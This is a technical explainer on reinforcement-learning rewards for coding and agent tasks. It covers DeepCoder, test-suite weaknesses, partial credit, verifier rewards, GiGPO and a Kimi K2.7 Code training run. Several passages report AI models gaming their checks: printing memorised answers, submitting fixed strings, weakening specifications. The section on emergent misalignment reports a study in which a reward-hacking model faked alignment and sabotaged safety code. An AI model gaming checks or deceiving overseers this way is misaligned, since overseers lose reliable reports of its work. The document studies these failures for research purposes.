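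The developers used GRPO with DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and its exclusion of truncated rollouts from the update. They removed the KL penalty, as well as a bonus for varied output that had made training unstable. They filtered some of the problems by difficulty before training instead of using DAPO's dynamic sampling, which wastes generation time by discarding groups during training. Their software generated each batch while it trained on the previous one, which halved the training time for coding problems. The run still took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 processors, or about 13,400 processor-hours.

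### Longer answers and LiveCodeBench scores

LiveCodeBench lists the date of each problem, so evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data. DeepCoder's developers trained it on problems from May 2023 to July 2024 and tested it on problems from August 2024 to the start of February 2025.

Training began with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, and pass@1 reached 54%. At step 180 the developers doubled the limit, and the score rose to 58%. They then tested the finished model with a limit of 64,000 tokens, which it had never had in training:

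| Answer limit in tokens | Starting model (%) | DeepCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| 32,000 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| 64,000 | 53.0 | 60.6 |

The 7.6-point gain therefore depends on room for long answers. With 16,000 tokens, the finished model does worse than its starting model because many of its answers are too long to fit. Agentica attributes the gain at 64,000 tokens to excluding truncated rollouts, which meant that training never penalized the model for running out of space. The model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, also rose from 1,791 to 1,936.

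At release, DeepCoder's 60.6% was close to the 60.9% of OpenAI's o3-mini at its low effort setting. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* later used the same 24,000 problems to train the newer Qwen3-14B, raising its score on the next version of the benchmark from 60.79% to 67.87%. The benchmark has since lost much of its protection against leaked problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it in May 2026, when it held 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model trained since then could have seen all of them, so a high score today is weaker evidence than it was for DeepCoder.

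### What a test suite can miss

An answer key in mathematics fixes one value, and a wrong argument seldom reaches it by luck. A test suite only samples a program's behaviour. This Python function is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5] and 7 for [0, 7, 7], so it passes three tests. For [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list. If the other rollouts in its group fail the tests, training makes this mistake more likely.

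Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but slowly. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 15 random tests with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, and 200 random tests with probability 13%. DeepCoder used tests with long inputs instead of random ones. Long inputs are good at exposing slow programs, but the list that exposes this bug has only two numbers.

Running the tests also takes time, whereas comparing two short answers takes almost none. *Code-R1*, another open project, measured a rate of about 20 programs a second on 192 processor cores when each program ran in its own container. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 programs takes about 51 seconds. Nous Research ran every available test, hundreds per problem on average, with limits of 15 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory.

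The opposite error, rejecting a correct solution, happens in both mathematics and programming. In mathematics, the usual cause is differences in notation. In programming, it may be a wrong test, a mismatch between the sandbox and the original judging system, or a problem with several valid outputs whose tests accept only one. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), from NVIDIA, removed problems of this last kind before training.

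### How much weak tests harm training

Weak tests are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training on code, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. It also points out that these errors don't average out, because a wrong program that passes weak tests is rewarded every time the model writes it.

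*AceReason-Nemotron* tested both kinds of error by mixing bad problems into its training data. When tests rejected correct programs, the model stopped improving early, possibly because it had learned to avoid correct algorithms. Weak tests also did harm. The paper cited DeepCoder's training set as a notable example of weak tests, although DeepCoder's score did improve during training.

Two experiments in which models edit existing software repositories found different benefits from training with stronger tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks and trained on the same tasks with the old and the new tests. The run with stronger tests scored 59.1 at step 200, while the other had not exceeded 55.5 by step 350. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) found that about a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model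 on 512 tasks with added tests. Reward on those tasks fell by 13 points, but using the added tests to regrade patches from a model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much, so the stricter tests apparently changed the scores without changing the policy.

The second experiment was much smaller, and its new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, so most of the false rewards remained. That may explain the disagreement, though the two experiments also used different tasks.

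Adding tests can catch more wrong solutions but also reject correct ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) built about 200 varied tests per contest problem because the roughly 100 in an existing collection were too alike. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports one problem where generated tests cut the rate of wrong passes from 20.28% to 3.00% but also cut the acceptance of correct solutions from 100% to 80.52%. On other problems, some generated tests used inputs that the problem statement had ruled out.

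### Partial credit

DeepCoder gives a program that passes 14 of 15 tests the same reward as one that doesn't run. On hard problems, many groups of sampled programs therefore contain no success to learn from. One remedy is to reward the fraction of tests passed. The French company Mistral tried this in *Magistral* (2025), hoping for a richer signal, but noted that it might also reward incorrect solutions.

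DeepCoder's developers gave no partial credit because they thought it could lead to reward hacking (Bansal, 2025, *DeepCoder-14B*). VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* gives two examples of what they wanted to prevent: printing memorised answers to the public tests, and handling simple cases without solving the main problem. Contest problems usually include a few worked examples, so with partial credit a program that only prints those answers could earn some reward.

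*Agnostics* (2025) reports an example of this. It trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to write Lua programs, and gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". This shows a risk of partial credit, but this form of it was unusually careless because a program could earn it without passing a single test.

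Li and colleagues made the cleaner comparison. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion weights for 768 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per step, and changed only the reward. With GRPO, the results averaged over two benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Reward | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All or nothing | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fraction of tests | 40.9 | 55.6 |
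| Qwen3-4B | All or nothing | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fraction of tests | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All or nothing | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fraction of tests | 22.8 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first model but didn't improve its final performance. It also didn't enable the model to solve new problems, since for 97% of the training tasks, either both versions of the model could solve the task or neither could.

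Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did give a richer signal, with at least three different rewards in 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal. But that fraction is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, if four rollouts in a group of eight use a brute-force method that is too slow for large inputs, they might pass 80% of the tests, while the other four use the right algorithm with a small bug and pass 20%. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the brute-force programs get advantages of +1 and the nearly correct ones get −1. An all-or-nothing reward would have given all eight programs the same score and left the group out of the update, which is better than reinforcing the brute-force method.

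Other researchers have tried to repair partial credit. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests k* that a program passes before its first failure, out of |T| tests in all, and squares the fraction:

$$R=\left(\frac{k^*}{|T|}\right)^2$$

A program that first fails on the twelfth of 15 tests gets 0.54 instead of the 0.73 that the plain fraction would give, so passing every test matters more. *Beyond Binary* (2026) weights tests by difficulty, because easy tests are numerous and would otherwise dominate the total. Li and colleagues tried their own difficulty weighting on the first model in the table, and also tried switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through the run. Neither clearly beat using all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

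This evidence suggests that DeepCoder's developers lost little by not giving partial credit. Their starting model already solved about half of its test problems, so many groups of sampled solutions probably contained both correct and incorrect ones. The case for partial credit is stronger when full success is very rare, but these experiments hardly tested that situation.

### When the habit of cheating spreads

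The function that returns 0 for negative lists is a real attempt at the task, but it earns the reward because the tests miss its bug. In richer coding environments, a policy can also learn to pass without attempting the task, by interfering with the check or tailoring its output to it. All-or-nothing rewards don't prevent this, since passing the check this way still earns the full reward.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns such tricks changes in other ways. They took a pretrained model, gave it knowledge of reward hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to hack. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing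 tests. It faked good behaviour to hide other aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted to sabotage safety research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

Three measures worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack, but this no longer leads to other misconduct, presumably because the model has not learned to see itself as breaking a rule.

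Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new hacks in new environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. One obvious difference is that Anthropic's experiment used synthetic documents, which may have taught the model what kind of character cheats as well as how to cheat. Better checks are useful either way, because a policy can't learn a hack that is never rewarded.

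### Rewarding programs that a proof tool accepts

A program verifier is a stricter check than any test suite. It tries to prove that a program meets a specification, which formally states what the program must do, for every allowed input. For the list example, the specification would require that the result be in the list and that no element be larger. A verifier would reject the faulty function even if nobody had thought to test negative numbers.

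The programmer usually has to help the verifier by adding annotations such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both the code and these annotations. The model has up to 20 turns to submit programs and read the verifier's error messages, and GRPO compares whole episodes.

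Their reward gives partial credit for what the verifier can prove. Before training, the software counts how many obligations of each kind c the task contains. These include postconditions (what must hold when the program finishes) and safety conditions such as staying inside an array. If N_c is that count, e_c the number of failures and w_c a weight, the score for partial proofs is

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad r_c=\frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c}$$

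where the sums cover only the kinds that the task contains. When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety conditions 0.5. A program that meets one of two postconditions and all its safety conditions therefore gets (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67. The full score of a submission is

$$s=\Omega-1\cdot[\text{audit failed}]-3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}]+2\cdot[\text{verified, proof intact}]$$

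with each bracket equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The audit and the proof check are there because a verifier can be cheated too, by weakening the specification or telling the tool to assume what it should prove. A submission that assumes its conclusion scores −2 at best, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. Untrained models altered the specification or failed the proof check in 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on their size. In the largest model, which has 35 billion weights, training brought this close to zero. The proof check works from a list of forbidden constructs, however, so it is only as good as that list.

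On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, the largest model's success rate at writing code with its proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with an all-or-nothing reward in the same setup raised it to 71.0%, and SFT on reference proofs lowered it to 53.2%. Ma and colleagues selected the best checkpoint of each run on the same held-out tasks, so the scores after training are all biased somewhat upward.

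They attribute the 22.5-point gap to groups in which every attempt fails, but that can't be the whole explanation. On a second task, where the model adds only the annotations to finished code, it started from a similar 67.4%, yet the two rewards led to almost the same result, 76.7% and 75.2%. Better evidence for partial credit comes from SWE-Proof, which is based on real changes to Python projects. Training raised the share of annotation tasks the model could complete there from 3.1% to 68.8%. Unproved obligations probably show what is missing better than failed tests do, and the bonus of 2 keeps the reward for a complete proof well above the reward for a partial one.

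A proof covers only what is in the specification. The verifier in SWE-Proof checks a formal model of the required behaviour, not the repository, so Ma and colleagues also had the model write an actual patch, which they graded with hidden tests. The reward rose with newly passing tests and fell with tests the patch broke. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% when a second model, trained only to write annotations, helped with the proofs. Without the second model, the share showed no reliable upward trend.

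To test transfer, they ran the trained models on three collections that they had kept out of training. Dafny and Nagini, a verifier for Python, were familiar from training, while Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, was new. The table also gives the share of turns in which the output contained no action that the software could parse:

| Collection and task | Verified, before → after (%) | Unparseable turns, before → after (%) |
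|---|---|---|
| Dafny, code and proof | 67.9 → 92.4 | 18.6 → 13.2 |
| Dafny, annotations only | 54.5 → 70.0 | 31.4 → 15.5 |
| Nagini, code and proof | 40.7 → 54.4 | 27.6 → 7.8 |
| Nagini, annotations only | 23.1 → 36.4 | 34.6 → 25.3 |
| Verus, code and proof | 17.2 → 36.6 | 51.0 → 70.4 |
| Verus, annotations only | 9.5 → 13.1 | 56.3 → 32.8 |

Every success rate rose, although the gains on Nagini fall short of the usual 5% significance level and the gain on Verus annotations could easily be chance. On Verus code generation, success more than doubled even though unparseable turns became more common. The trained model used up all its turns in 91% of those episodes, but the well-formed programs it did produce were much more likely to verify. Ma and colleagues attributed the failures to the unfamiliar syntax of Rust and Verus. If they are right, the model carried over some skill in proving programs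 correct to Verus, even though it often couldn't produce a usable turn there.

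## Household and shopping tasks: GiGPO and credit for single steps

When Ma and colleagues trained models to write provably correct programs over several turns, the verifier scored every submission. Most agentic tasks give much less feedback. An agent looking for a mug may search ten cupboards before it earns any reward, and the training software must then identify which moves helped. Researchers often study this problem in two simulations, ALFWorld and WebShop.

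### ALFWorld and WebShop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a visual household simulator into a text game. The game gives the agent a goal, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, and describes where the agent is and what it can see there. The agent answers with a command, such as to go to the sink or take a mug from a table. If the command fails, the game replies only "Nothing happens". The 3,553 training tasks fall into six types. All require the agent to find an object, and some also require it to clean, heat or cool the object before putting it in the right place.

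Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shopping site with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent gets a written request and moves between four kinds of page: search, results, product and product details. It types queries on the search page and clicks buttons on the others. Buying a product ends the episode, and the site then scores the purchase:

$$r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{att}}+m_{\text{opt}}+m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}}+n_{\text{opt}}+1}$$

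The request names n_att attributes and n_opt options, and the product matches m_att and m_opt of them. m_price is 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise, and r_type lowers the score for the wrong kind of product. For example, if the request is for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in the color "black and blue" for under $90, a pair of red sneakers that meets the other three conditions scores 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as success, and Yao and colleagues' best human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time.

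Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained agents in both simulations. They gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracted 0.1 for each invalid action. They did this even on WebShop, where they could have used the graded score. Episodes lasted at most 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. In each turn, the model saw the goal, the two previous observations and actions, the current observation and the list of allowed actions. It then wrote some reasoning and chose an action.

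### One reward for fifty turns

Suppose an agent attempts the mug task in eight rollouts and succeeds in two. As in the mathematics example, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful rollout began with a pointless trip to the sink, training makes that trip more likely. If the agent found and washed the mug in a failed rollout but then put it in the wrong place, training makes finding and washing the mug less likely.

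These errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, since pointless trips also occur in failures, but this takes more rollouts when each one contains dozens of decisions. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. Elsewhere in the same survey, Zhang rejects any general multiplier of this kind, which seems safer because the noise also depends on the task and the policy. Zhang also reports a practical symptom called the echo trap, in which agents trained with one reward per episode settle into repeating the same actions.

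The direct remedy is to try several actions from every state and continue each one to the end of the task. With seven alternatives at each of 50 turns, this adds 350 partial rollouts to each original rollout, which Feng and colleagues considered too much computation.

### How GiGPO compares single steps

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) finds states that recur in rollouts the software has already generated, and compares what happened after each action taken from the same state. States recur because all eight attempts at a task start in the same place, and a poorly trained agent often returns to states it has already visited.

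GiGPO first gives each rollout τ_i an episode advantage, A^E(τ_i), which is the GRPO advantage computed from the rollout's total reward. The divisor, F, is either the standard deviation or 1, as in Dr. GRPO.

Next, the software groups the steps by state. For each distinct state s, which Feng and colleagues call an anchor state, it lists every action the model took there, in any rollout and at any turn. One rollout can contribute several actions to the list.

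Each listed action then gets a discounted return, which counts the rewards from that turn onwards but gives less weight to later ones:

$$R_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k^{(i)}$$

Here r_k is the reward at turn k, T is the last turn and γ is 0.95, so a reward five turns away counts for 77% of its value. The step advantage compares this return with the other returns in the same list, G(s):

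$$A^S\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)=\frac{R_t^{(i)}-\operatorname{mean}_{G(s)}R}{F_{G(s)}}$$

F_G(s) is again the standard deviation, this time of the returns in the list, or 1. The two advantages are then added:

$$A\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)=A^E(\tau_i)+\omega\,A^S\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Feng and colleagues set ω to 1 and did not tune it. Every token the model wrote in a turn gets that turn's A. The rest of the objective, including the clipping and KL penalty, is the same as in GRPO.

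### Two rollouts in one kitchen

Suppose the task is to put a mug in the coffee machine, and two rollouts start at the same kitchen counter. The mug is on the dining table. In the first rollout, the agent goes to the sink, finds nothing and returns to the counter. It then goes to the table, takes the mug, walks to the coffee machine and puts the mug in at turn 6. In the second, it goes to the stove and never finds the mug. Let success be worth 1, and let F be 1 throughout. The counter appears three times:

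| Rollout and turn | Action | Return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, turn 1 | Go to the sink | 0.774 | +0.230 | +0.5 | +0.730 |
| First, turn 3 | Go to the table | 0.857 | +0.314 | +0.5 | +0.814 |
| Second, turn 1 | Go to the stove | 0 | −0.544 | −0.5 | −1.044 |

GiGPO ranks going to the table above going to the sink, which GRPO can't do. But the pointless trip to the sink still gets a positive advantage, even larger than the one for taking the mug. Taking the mug gets only the episode advantage of +0.5 because no other step shared its state. The step advantages compare only actions taken from the same state, so they don't show which states matter.

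The benefit is clearer if the second rollout also succeeds, by going straight to the table. GRPO then provides no learning signal, because both rewards are equal. In GiGPO, the returns at the counter are 0.774, 0.857 and 0.857, so choosing the sink has an advantage of −0.056 and choosing the table has one of +0.028. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −1.41 and +0.71, which strongly favours the shorter route. If both rollouts fail, GiGPO provides no signal either, apart from penalties for invalid actions.

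Luck also affects the step advantages. The trip to the stove gets −0.544 because the rest of that rollout went badly, but the real mistake may have come 20 turns later. *AdaStep* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating how much of the variation in returns at a state comes from the choice of action. It gives the step advantage less weight where that share is small.

### Success rates on the two simulations

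Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights for 150 iterations, each with eight rollouts of 16 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| PPO, with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
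| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

With F set to 1, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13.3 points on ALFWorld and 10.6 on WebShop with the smaller model, and by 12.6 and 9.1 points with the larger one. On ALFWorld, the smaller model trained with GiGPO also beat the larger one trained with GRPO. GiGPO's lead over PPO is less certain, because on WebShop with the larger model it is only 4.1 or 6.5 points, depending on F, and single runs varied by about 3 to 5 points.

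On WebShop with the smaller model, step-level credit helped about as much as DAPO's higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling. Those two changes raised GRPO's result from 56.8% to 66.1% without step-level credit. Adding them to GiGPO gave 75.0%, so the gains from step-level credit and from DAPO's changes seem to be largely independent.

Feng and colleagues also removed each advantage in turn, using the smaller model. Without the step advantage, performance fell most on WebShop and the harder household tasks, such as cooling an object or finding two objects. Without the episode advantage, performance fell substantially on every task. One likely reason is that a step then gets no signal if its state occurs only once.

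Grouping the states and computing the step advantages added 0.54 seconds to each iteration, about 0.15% of the 363 seconds that everything else took. The paper gives the figure as under 0.002%, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added. GiGPO needs no more memory than GRPO, and the smaller model was trained on two H100 processors. Other researchers have since used GiGPO to study agents under tight turn limits and to train models one layer at a time.

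### Search questions

The third test was answering questions with a search engine, in at most four turns. Exact repeats of a state are rarer in this task because search results are long texts, so Feng and colleagues treated two states as the same if their texts were more than 90% similar. Averaged over seven question sets, a model with 3 billion weights trained with GiGPO scored 42.1%, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1, an earlier method for training models to use search. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 47.2% and 38.5%.

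Much of that lead comes from a single question set, Bamboogle, on which GiGPO's 3-billion-weight model scored 64.1% and Search-R1's 26.4%. Without Bamboogle, the average lead shrinks from 9.6 points to 4.9. The comparison also lacks a plain GRPO run in the same setup, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from step-level credit. The 7-billion-weight model did make few searches, about 0.9 on average for simple questions and 1.6 for those that required combining facts. Feng and colleagues suggest that GiGPO discourages repeated queries because asking the same thing twice leads back to the same state.

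### When states do not recur

Even on ALFWorld, many states occur only once. Feng and colleagues report that the share stayed below 35% throughout training. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps had no match. Another 25% to 30% were in groups of two or three, where a single lucky rollout can decide the comparison.

Group sizes also change as the agent improves. At iteration 10, more than a fifth of Feng and colleagues' groups had at least ten members, because the agent kept looping. By iteration 140, most had six to eight, roughly one step from each rollout. If the agent takes the same action in all eight rollouts, the returns differ only because of what happens later, and comparing them gives no information about that choice. Training doesn't remove every loop. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes a GiGPO-trained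 agent that went back to a countertop after noting in its reasoning that it had already checked it. This is a single case from a paper proposing a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how often such loops happen.

Free conversation is a harder test for GiGPO. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applied it to groups of four dialogues and counted two states as the same only if the model's entire input was identical. Once the dialogues diverged, later turns had no matches and received only the episode advantage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO when no states match, so it loses its benefit without doing harm.

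Open-ended software work is probably more like the dialogues than the kitchen tasks. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. Neither obvious rule works well for a software project. If the state is the contents of the files, every turn before the first edit has the same state, whether or not the agent has found the bug. If the state includes everything the agent has read and done, almost no states match after the first few turns. Under either rule, two agents that make the same repair with different variable names will not share a state again.

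Looser matching helps only if similar texts describe similar situations. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* drops the groups and compares each step with all the others, giving more weight to steps whose states share more distinctive words. That seems reasonable for kitchen tasks. In code, however, the faulty function for finding the largest number in a list can be fixed by changing the starting value in its second line from 0 to the first number in the list. The two versions are more than 90% identical, so Feng and colleagues' similarity rule could group a working program with a broken one.

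Long episodes cause a separate problem with discounting. If an agent succeeds at turn 100, the reward of 10 is worth only 0.06 at turn 1, less than the 0.1 penalty for a single invalid action. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale but also enlarges small differences due to chance. A discount factor γ closer to 1 would give early actions more credit for success but weaken the preference for short routes.

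### Critics, process rewards and turn-level rewards

A learned critic doesn't need states to recur, because a neural network can estimate the value of a state it has never seen. If V(s) is its prediction of future reward from state s, the credit for a step is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the counter and 0.7 once the mug is in view. Going to the table then receives a credit of 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.3, or about +0.37, even if the agent later drops the mug. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea without a second network. It estimates a state's value from the average result of rollouts with the same recent history, and includes similar states when too few rollouts match.

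A critic uses extra memory and makes errors. In Feng and colleagues' runs, PPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one. Some newer critics evaluate whole turns instead of tokens. Zhang describes one, AgentPRM, that learned from an eighth as many samples as it takes to label each step by playing out continuations from it. Another method, SWEET-RL, shows its critic the correct answer during training but never shows it to the agent. This helps when an action looks sensible at the time and only the answer shows that it was a mistake.

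Process rewards are harder to use for agents than in mathematics. Playing out continuations from a turn requires restoring a browser or a working copy of a project to its state at that turn, which can take seconds or minutes each time. Some methods therefore reward turns directly. Zhang describes one that uses a program to check turns with testable results, such as database queries, and a language model to judge the rest, such as planning. In the method's own experiments, this combination beat either kind of reward alone. Another method, HCAPO, asks a language model to review a finished rollout and predict what other actions would have led to. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the predictions may be wrong.

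Zhang does not rank these methods, because the experiments differ too much. Of 42 papers that the survey checked in detail, 40 compared their method with one that gives a single reward per episode, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 10 repeated the training. The survey also found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computing is better spent on more rollouts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as rollouts get longer.

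For household and shopping tasks, the survey suggests GiGPO, AgentPRM or a version of PPO that works on whole turns. For software repositories, it omits GiGPO and suggests HCAPO and CARL, among others. CARL trains only on the turns where the policy was least certain what to do, and it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. However, the benchmarks Zhang lists for CARL involve answering questions by searching, which is a much shorter task than repairing a large program.

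## Software repositories: training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks

Researchers have tested most methods for step-level credit on tasks much shorter than repairing a large program. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, did not use step-level credit in a run it published in October 2026. It gave every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage and focused on scoring the finished work carefully. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks and then testing it on six outside benchmarks.

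The starting model came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) presents it as a model for long software projects. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. It was already a competent agent before the run, solving 60.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository repairs.

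### Repository tasks and terminal tasks

In each of the 1,000 repository tasks, the agent gets a snapshot of a real project and a written request for a change. Two groups of tests grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour, so they fail on the original project and pass with the task author's patch. Pass-to-pass tests check existing behaviour and pass with or without the patch. If the request were to repair the function that returns 0 for negative lists, a test on [−4, −2] would be fail-to-pass and a test on [3, 1, 2] would be pass-to-pass.

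Experts wrote every task from scratch. The specifications list requirements that a program can check one at a time, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what must stay the same. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests come from the project's own suite, and in about half the tasks, the task's author added hidden pass-to-pass tests.

In the 700 terminal tasks, the agent has to produce something in a working command-line environment. Hidden verifiers, also written by experts, score the final state of the environment against a set of criteria. The agent gets no reference solution in either kind of task, so it has to find its own evidence that its work is correct.

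Good hidden checks are hard to find. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) screened a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks and found at least one flaw, such as a weak verifier, in more than 60% of them. Training on less than 30% of the collection produced larger gains than training on all of it, although their method also penalised agents for getting stuck in loops.

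### Partial credit behind a gate

When a rollout ends, the software runs all the checks on the final state. The reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{every pass-to-pass test passes}]\cdot\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F}F_j$$

where N_F is the number of checks on the requested behaviour and F_j is the result of the j-th one, from 0 to 1. The first factor, the gate, is 1 if all the old behaviour survives and 0 otherwise. A rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but fails 1 of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns 0. Terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is simply the fraction of criteria met.

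Using the fraction of all tests passed as the reward would work badly. With 12 requested checks and 100 old ones, an agent that changed nothing would earn 100/112, or 0.89, and an agent that added the whole feature but broke one old behaviour would earn 0.99. Leaving the old tests out of the fraction removes the reward for doing nothing, and the gate removes the reward for work that breaks old behaviour. Without the gate, a policy could increase its reward by breaking old behaviour whenever that made new requirements easier to meet. However, the gate also means that a complete feature with one regression earns no more than an untouched project, and that one unreliable old test can wipe out the reward for good work.

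### Groups that carry no signal

As in mathematics, a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal when all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, and the case for partial credit rests on how often that happens. If each rollout passes with probability q, the chance of such a silent group is

$$q^8+(1-q)^8$$

which is 43% at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05. Partial credit lets most of these groups contribute. If no rollout finishes the task, but four satisfy 9 of the 12 checks and four satisfy 6, they get advantages of +1 and −1. A group stays silent if every rollout earns the same reward, for instance because all eight broke something.

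Partial credit can also lead training to reinforce unfinished work. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, three satisfy all 12 checks, four satisfy 11, and one breaks an old test. The rewards are 1, 0.92 and 0, with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The four unfinished rollouts get an advantage of +0.26, so training makes them more likely. Under a pass-or-fail reward, their advantage would be −0.77.

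Mehta and colleagues did not train a version with a pass-or-fail reward, or one without the gate, so the run can't show how much partial credit or the gate contributed. In competition programming, partial credit brought no lasting gain over pass-or-fail rewards. A gain is more plausible here because each check corresponds to a stated requirement, unlike a contest problem's tests.

### GSPO and the training set-up

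The run used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba for its Qwen models. GRPO computes a probability ratio ρ for each token and clips each one separately. GSPO takes the geometric mean of those ratios over the whole rollout:

$$s_i(\theta)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/L_i}$$

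It then maximises

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

so clipping removes an entire rollout from the update instead of single tokens. The limits are tiny because an average over thousands of tokens moves little. Zheng and colleagues used 0.0003 and 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.0004 means that the rollout as a whole has become about 55 times as probable.

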